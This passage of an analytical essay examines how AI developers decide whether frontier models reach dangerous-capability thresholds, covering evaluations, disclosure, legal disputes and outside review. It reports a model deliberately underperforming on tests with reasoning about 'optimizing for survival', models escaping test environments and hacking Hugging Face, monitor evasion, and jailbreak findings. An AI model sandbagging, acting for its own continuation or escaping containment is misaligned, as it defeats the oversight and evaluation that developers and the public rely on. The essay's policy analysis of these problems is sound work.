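| Above the level | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Below the level | 540 | 360 | 900 |
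| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |
| Share above the level | 14% | 3% | 10% |

If Heron passes the test, the chance that it has reached the level rises to about 14%. If it fails, the chance falls to about 3%. Both figures are above the 2% cut-off, so a developer using that cut-off would escalate whatever the result. The result also wouldn't change the decision of a developer waiting for proof, since even 14% is far from proof.

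With a somewhat better test, one that only 40% of the weaker models passed, a fail would bring the probability down to 1.8%, just under the cut-off. Two fails on independent tests as weak as the original would bring it down to 0.7%. But tests of the same model are rarely independent. If the testers gave Heron poor tools, it may have failed both tests for that reason.

Showing that Heron has reached the level would take much longer. The developer, if 10% sure at the start, would need 13 independent passes in a row to become 95% sure.

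The starting estimate also matters a great deal. If it were 5% instead of 10%, a single fail would lower the probability to 1.3% and rule the level out. Developers have to base that estimate largely on how close the previous model came and how fast models are improving, so two honest assessors can get the same score on the same test and reach opposite conclusions.

### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

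Anthropic began preparing to move to ASL-3 before it had the results for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 applied to models that could give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with CBRN weapons. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was below that threshold but had improved on some related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put stronger safeguards on its next top model whether or not it had shown they were necessary.

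The results, when they came, were mixed.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without the model | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the unaided score, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
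| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 had been |
| Designing DNA that gets past screening | A complete, workable design for at least one pathogen | Not achieved |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, so the model strictly passed as safe, but Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3.

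That was a sensible reading of a small trial. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. If the true average without the model had been 20%, the 63% average with it would have given a ratio of 3.15. However, every participant made at least one critical error, which suggests a lower risk.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, points out that the upper mark, set at five times a score of 25%, was 125%. Unless the scoring allowed more than 100%, no model could have reached that mark, and a developer waiting for proof from the ratio would never have got it.

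Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found that the model substantially increased risk in parts of acquiring a weapon, but they also found critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, or how much a better written plan would help someone succeed. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the specific risk was helping a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon. Even a small probability of a loss that large is enough to justify escalating.

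Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 while it was still working out whether the model needed that standard, and said it might return to the lower one if not.

Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, more leniently than Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the zone that was supposed to trigger more evaluation, but Anthropic noted that these scores were below the rule-in mark and kept the model at ASL-2. Other evidence supported that decision better, since Sonnet 4 raised planning scores by a factor of only 1.7 and Deloitte found it clearly less capable than Opus 4. But on the two virology tasks, Anthropic accepted a lack of proof as reassurance, which its own default was meant to prevent.

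Ho and Berg concluded that the tests used by AI companies did not provide strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to develop a biological weapon. They argued that low scores are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous, because written tests leave out laboratory skill and access to equipment. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in escalating. The two views are consistent, because a developer with a cut-off near 2% should escalate unless it has strong evidence that the model is not dangerous.

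### OpenAI's biology level

OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software tools, as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which was OpenAI's threshold for High.

OpenAI's main reason was that earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and it believed that several recent improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model over it. Anthropic had noticed the same danger in one of its own tests, which had no pass mark, so it could only compare Claude Opus 4 with the previous model. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, a developer can cross a threshold without ever seeing a change large enough to worry about.

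There was little evidence about novices. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than o3 on hard virology questions and did worse on two other sets. But partway through testing, it had begun to answer after a single short burst of reasoning, so its low scores on those two sets were poor evidence of what it could do.

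Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, whereas the threshold concerns novices. The model's mistakes could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

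A developer that waited for proof would have had little reason to act on this. Boaz Barak of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as a practice other developers should copy.

OpenAI used nearly the same wording in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. In February 2026 it was still treating its new models as High in biology.

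### OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High for cybersecurity and the first model of any kind to which it gave that treatment. OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set what it called a canary threshold for each test. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes passing all three thresholds as "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

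These three tests therefore served to rule out the High level. Earlier models had failed at least one, and OpenAI had judged them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High.

The model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on a set of professional hacking challenges and scored only slightly higher on the consistency test, 90% against 87%. The consistency test uses flaws in real web applications. OpenAI ran it on 34 problems with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If this test was the main evidence for that, a few lucky attempts could have changed the earlier model's level.

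The largest change was in the third test, which simulates attacks on whole networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. A scenario counted as complete if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. The simulated networks lacked a hardened target's defences and monitoring, which could disrupt a real attack, and the model failed the scenario in which it had to evade detection.

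Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the problems in another set of realistic attack scenarios. This result did not rule out High, because OpenAI had not chosen that set as one of its three necessary tests. Adding it afterwards would have been a mistake, because a developer that runs enough tests will usually find one that its model fails.

A low score is also less reassuring if the model may have deliberately underperformed. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. In the example with Heron, suppose that models above the level fail the test 30% of the time because some of them deliberately underperform. A fail then lowers the probability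 that the model is above the level only from 10% to about 8%. OpenAI guards against a related error in its biology tests by counting a refusal to answer as a success.

### When the tests run out

A rule-out test works only while models below the level tend to fail it. If 99% of models pass whether or not they are dangerous, the test is what researchers call saturated, and a pass leaves the probability that Heron is dangerous unchanged at 10%.

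In one of the software tests Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4, the model had to remove near-duplicate entries from a large file. Anthropic had decided that a model could count as below the relevant threshold only if it succeeded in fewer than 20% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, about 33%, and Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out.

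When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, the developer counts the result as reassurance, but when it passes, the developer retires the test and looks for reassurance elsewhere. This is logical but open to abuse. The cautious default works only if the developer moves to a higher level when it runs out of good tests. If the developer can turn to weaker evidence each time, it may never have to move up.

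METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to estimate the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. The estimate requires some tasks the model can do and enough longer ones that it can't.

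By early 2026, METR was short of long tasks for measuring AI models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the result as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

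If a developer had set a level at 40 hours, that result could not show whether Mythos Preview had reached it. The lengths of the longest tasks were also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

METR released an update in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's staff judged the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful. Models can again fail tasks like these, but a person has to score them, so the result depends on that person's judgement. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these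 capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out its entry-level research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 had become more subjective. Most of its automated tests for that threshold were saturated by then, and *The Memo* (2026) quotes the system card's conclusion that they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling the level out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

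The 16 Anthropic employees surveyed probably knew the model's strengths and weaknesses better than any outside tester. But they were judging their own company's model, and their responses were not independent because they were colleagues who used it for similar work. Estimates of how much the model increased productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that Anthropic had relied on the survey to go ahead when it could no longer use its rule-out methods. He also thought that every other developer had a worse system.

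Anthropic placed the model below the threshold but still did much of what crossing it would have required. The threshold called for stronger security, which was already in place, and a written case that the risk from a misaligned model was acceptably low. Anthropic wrote its sabotage report to that standard so that less would depend on the disputed judgement. This was a good solution because it took little extra work, which in the formula means a small C and therefore a low cut-off. A developer that can meet a level's requirements by writing a report has little reason to argue about whether the model is at that level.

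METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better as a result. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have used that evidence when deciding whether to release the model.

Anthropic moved further away from yes-or-no answers with Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, describes less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. This may be more honest when tests are saturated, but it makes it harder to tell when the company is obliged to act.

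### What precaution costs

Setting C at 1 implies that needless safeguards are a small burden, which was mostly true of the biology safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic used AI classifiers that checked users' inputs and the model's outputs and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to require moderately more computing power. It also let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

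The harm done by restrictions is harder to limit in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model and required people who often used its riskier functions to verify their identity. A security researcher who is slowed down or turned away may leave a flaw for an attacker to find. The Decoder reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to look for flaws and fixed 423 security issues in April 2026. If restrictions had kept Mozilla from using such a model, the lost repairs would have been part of C.

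Raising C from 1 to 10 while keeping L at 50 moves the cut-off from 2% to 17%. The 14% probability given by Heron's pass would fall below that, so it would no longer justify escalating. The argument for precaution is therefore weaker for hacking than for biological weapons, although a 17% cut-off is still far below proof.

Applying safeguards early also gives a developer time to improve them. Anthropic expected its first attempt at the ASL-3 safeguards to have faults, and it wanted to find and fix them before a model definitely needed the safeguards.

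Raising the level often as a precaution can also make it mean less. If models are escalated at a probability of 14%, about six out of seven escalations would be false alarms. That can be the right policy when a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but people who keep hearing that models are "High" and then see nothing happen may stop paying attention.

The public also loses track of which levels are provisional. In its announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described a precaution taken without definitive evidence, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had.

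A developer could reduce the confusion by listing precautionary levels separately and setting a deadline for confirming or lifting each one. Without a deadline, it has little incentive to finish the evaluation once the safeguards are working. Meeting the deadline would often require better evidence than written tests can provide. For biology, Ho and Berg suggest laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because a trial for every new model could be too expensive.

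## What publishing the criteria does

A developer can publish the criterion for a risk level but withhold most of what an outsider needs to check whether a model meets it. It can also publish the tests and their pass marks, the evidence from those tests, and its decision on whether the model has reached the level. If it published only the criterion and the decision, readers would know what it had decided but would have to trust its reasons.

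| | OpenAI, for GPT-5.3-Codex | Anthropic, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Published in full | Published in full, with footnotes on some terms |
| Tests and pass marks | Describes the tests, keeps some questions private, gives no pass marks for cybersecurity | Does not name its tests in advance |
| Evidence | Test scores and a summary of its safeguards report | Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions |
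| Determination | Published with reasons | Published with reasons |

OpenAI promises these disclosures only for "major deployments", and it may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. A model that stays inside the company could therefore reach a level without the public being told. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models if the company judges that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. GovAI wrote in early 2026 that no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

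The missing cyber marks are a gap. If the consistency test was what kept GPT-5.3-Codex's predecessor below High, the mark was above the predecessor's 87% and no higher than GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%. Readers have to work this out, and they can't confirm that OpenAI chose the mark before it saw the scores.

### Checking a company against its own words

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days of OpenAI disclosing the attack, outsiders were comparing it with OpenAI's published definition of Critical. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the criterion. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that it did on a plain reading, but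 saw that OpenAI might dispute this because the flaws the models exploited may not have been "of all severity levels". When Nolan asked whether the models met the standard, OpenAI replied only that it was reviewing the incident and would publish a report.

Because the criterion was published, Calvin and Johnston could ask a specific question instead of saying little more than that the attack was alarming. The framework did not oblige OpenAI to answer it.

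Old versions of a framework also help readers check whether a company has dropped a promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the current policy did not define ASL-4. Anthropic called the 2023 version outdated, and later added that the current one did give capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main version history did not mention the dropped promise, but a marked-up comparison linked from the same page discussed it.

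Employees can also cite the text when they object. Anyone at OpenAI may report a suspected violation of the framework, and may ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting violations and shows unredacted Risk Reports to staff with regular clearance. An internal rulebook could provide most of this. Publication adds some protection, because managers can't quietly reword a rule after someone objects to breaking it.

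Rivals can borrow from a published framework. In footnotes to the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy as the model for its reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta's framework as an influence on how it chooses which dangers to track. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top", and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Weaker commitments can spread the same way, and GovAI worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

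Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to create agreement about the risks. When a model crossed one, the company would take its evidence to governments and other developers and urge them to act. By February 2026 it had concluded that this mostly hadn't worked. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. This uncertainty may be a good enough reason for a company to restrict its own model, but it is a weak argument for making everyone else do the same.

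### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a public dispute arose over its rule that large developers must follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity when it released the model. The Midas Project alleged that the release lacked the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework requires at that level, and that OpenAI had therefore broken California's new AI safety law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

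The dispute was about the row for High cyber capability in a table in the Preparedness Framework. In the column on risks, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. Long-range autonomy here means taking a long series of actions, enough to carry out a threat such as a cyberattack, without a person directing them. In the next column, on safeguards, OpenAI wrote that large-scale internal use requires protections against misalignment, and did not make this requirement conditional on autonomy.

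OpenAI holds that the condition in the risk column applies to the safeguards too. It had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so on this reading it didn't have to apply misalignment safeguards. The Midas Project holds that the High rating was enough to require them. OpenAI had called its own wording "ambiguous" in the system card it published with the model, and had promised to clarify it in a later version. Calvin replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

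OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some independent support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from long before this model existed, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but qualified this with "probably". OpenAI also headed the safeguards column "guidelines".

But another part of the framework supports the Midas Project's position. It lists claims OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued that the model lacked autonomy in a safeguards report, where the Safety Advisory Group could assess the evidence, before relying on that claim. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but it acknowledged that this monitoring, which was not in real time, would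 not be adequate for such a report.

The evidence that the model lacked autonomy was thin. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI described the cyber results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that a US government testing centre had seen the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. None of this proves that the model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

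However, OpenAI used opposite defaults for the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because the model had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the cautious default to both, either reading of the table would have required the safeguards.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time, but in November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, the latter partly based on allegedly misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's testing.

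A similar complaint might be harder to bring now. OpenAI has designated a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California's law. It repeats the High and Critical cyber criteria almost word for word as tiers 2 and 3, but omits the list of required safeguards that accompanied them. OpenAI commits instead to "appropriate" measures that keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. A duty to follow published commitments may therefore lead a company to keep its more specific promises out of the document it designates for the law.

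The more specific promises may not guarantee much either. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices.

### Reasons to hold some things back

If a developer publishes its test questions, they can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then rise without any gain in ability. To avoid this, OpenAI keeps one set of biology questions unpublished and runs another test without web browsing. In tests of dangerous capabilities, leaked questions would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is usually safer than underestimating the danger.

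Publishing pass marks raises a different problem, because a model might learn them from its training data and deliberately score below them. Outside testers have already caught GPT-5.3-Codex underperforming on purpose. Publication doesn't make it easier for the developer to cheat, since it knows its own marks anyway. To keep the marks out of the training data, a developer could give them to an outside body before testing and publish them afterwards. It has no comparable reason to keep the criterion secret.

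**Help for attackers.** OpenAI withheld parts of its safeguards report on GPT-5.3-Codex, including information that might be useful to attackers, but the published parts still disclosed weaknesses. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which get forbidden answers across a whole set of requests, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 cases where the automated monitor failed to block something it should have blocked. Readers can roughly judge from these figures how strong the safeguards were, but can't learn from them how to defeat the safeguards.

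Trade secrets are harder to remove without losing the evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes disputes over information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property but also matters for judging a model's risks. The conflict is especially difficult for thresholds on automated AI research, because evidence that a model speeds up research may also show rivals how to do it. In METR's November 2026 report on this subject, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

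### The incentive not to declare a level

A company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a level if the required response is expensive. According to GovAI, Anthropic made this argument in 2026 about the old version of its own policy, under which reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Not declaring the threshold reached could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk.

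The cut-off for precautionary escalation, C / (C + L), shows how large the effect could be. C is the cost of needless safeguards, and L is the loss from missing a dangerous model. A company bears most of C, but much of L would fall on other people. If a company bears all of C and expects to pay for a tenth of L, the cut-off based on its own costs rises to C / (C + 0.1L).

| Required response | C | L | Cut-off for society | Cut-off for the company |
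|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest safeguards | 1 | 50 | 2% | 17% |
| A long pause | 10 | 50 | 17% | 67% |

These invented figures illustrate why a strict response can backfire. If there is a 40% chance that the model is dangerous, society would want the pause, but a company following its own interests would continue and call the evidence inconclusive.

Publishing the criterion makes it riskier for a company to stay silent when a model meets it, because outsiders can accuse the company of ignoring its own rule. It can also make it riskier to declare that a model meets the criterion. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. Any company that had published a high rating for a model would find it hard to deny knowing about the danger.

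Companies don't always follow this incentive. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both assigned models to a higher level without proof that the models had reached it. But Anthropic has said that it could implement its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, so its decision is weak evidence of what a company would do if the higher level required a long pause.

One remedy is to make the required response less demanding. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment and relied more on public reports. GovAI thinks this was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. The old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones, which would have tempted it to argue that its own model added little risk. Less demanding responses make it easier for a company to be honest about a model's risk level, but they also mean that the company does less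 after declaring one. Another remedy is to have someone outside the company check the determination.

### Who checks the determination

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a model needs outside testing. The Safety Advisory Group may ask for an independent opinion but doesn't have to. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

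Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" and the company considers the public version significantly redacted. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. The model must be able to fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security.

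Anthropic has arranged some reviews voluntarily. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its review of the automated research section of the company's February report, in an original and an updated version. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. The review therefore had some effect, but the main model it concerned, Claude Opus 4.6, had already been in public use for months.

Both companies have since invited assessors to work inside them, though the terms differ considerably. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16.

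| Assessor | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
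| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a further limit on Apollo, which cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had rerun a test until the model scored below the threshold. If Apollo couldn't establish this from the logs and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

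OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that the industry had no standards for such arrangements yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who welcomed the choice of assessors, also thought the access fell short of Altman's promise.

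Time also limits outside review. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Even with better access, most of the assessors at OpenAI would not check whether a model had reached a level. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring, Transluce at gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire at how models work internally during training. These subjects matter, but OpenAI's levels depend on what a model can do, so even a perfectly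 obedient model could be at Critical.

SecureBio's work at Anthropic comes closer, because the chapter it is reviewing covers the dangers addressed by two of the company's four thresholds. In mid-October, SecureBio was still reviewing a report from August.

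## How criteria change after incidents and experience

Outside assessors can only judge a decision against the criteria in force when the company made it, and companies keep revising their criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic both call their frameworks living documents. Revising them is sensible when the technology changes so fast, but it also lets a company avoid an inconvenient level by rewriting it.

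### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face attack

When two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, few of the rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied. The framework required safeguards before release or wide internal use for models rated High in cybersecurity, but required them during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. Astra, a model for which OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating in August, was not involved in the attack.

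The attack happened during testing, before release and outside ordinary internal use. A better definition of Critical would not have closed this gap, because a company has to test a model to learn its level. The testing can be dangerous, so safeguards that depend on the level may arrive too late. The company would have to choose safeguards for testing by guessing what the model might be able to do, perhaps from the previous model's level.

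OpenAI's monitoring had a gap in the same place, as it did not cover every training run or test in which a model could use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company had concentrated on the internal use of its best models and its main runs of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards. It considered these two activities the riskiest.

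OpenAI stopped several kinds of work, partly because of the attack and partly because of its early findings about Astra.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | From just after the attack, until OpenAI had cleared each one |
| RL training on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on August 18 |
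| Astra training and tests that did not meet the new security standard | Many still on hold on August 18 |
| Training and testing of its most capable models, after a second escape | 11 days from September |

In the second escape, on September 20, a research model in training got past the network isolation and gained limited access to the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI had described its stronger isolation a month earlier, so stricter written rules had not been enough to prevent the escape.

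Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

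If both steps took their full time, an hour would pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. The process also starts only when the system detects something, so a model that evades the detectors never triggers it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which shortens only the last step.

Even so, this rule is better designed than most in the framework. "Conclusively" is as vague as "many", and two engineers could disagree about whether an alert is a false alarm. But if they still disagree after half an hour, the activity stops, so the deadline resolves the dispute in favour of caution without anyone having to define "conclusively".

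OpenAI also changed which models the safeguards cover. It requires the new monitoring for all RL training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol. On August 7 it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. "As capable as Sol" is in effect a new capability threshold that isn't in the Preparedness Framework. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being watched, so OpenAI has some reason to argue later about which models count.

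OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It wanted to bring its safeguards together across training and release, and to account for the environments in which future models will work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* adds that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds OpenAI had imagined years before. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. This is plausible because Critical is the top level, so once a model reaches it, OpenAI has no higher level to signal that a later model is more dangerous.

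The rewritten framework had not appeared by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major RL run. OpenAI's aspiration is for these documents to be safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

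OpenAI's strictest rules are in blog posts, while its formal criteria date from April 2025. A blog post usually has no version number or list of changes, so a company can abandon a rule in one more quietly than it can amend a framework. California also requires a company to follow the framework it designates, and OpenAI's designated document is older than these rules. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If many of the others happened before July, OpenAI had earlier reasons to revise its criteria.

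### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made the largest revision so far, and no incident prompted it. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, omits that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay its work only in certain situations that depend on its rivals.

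| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' overall protection, with delays if needed |
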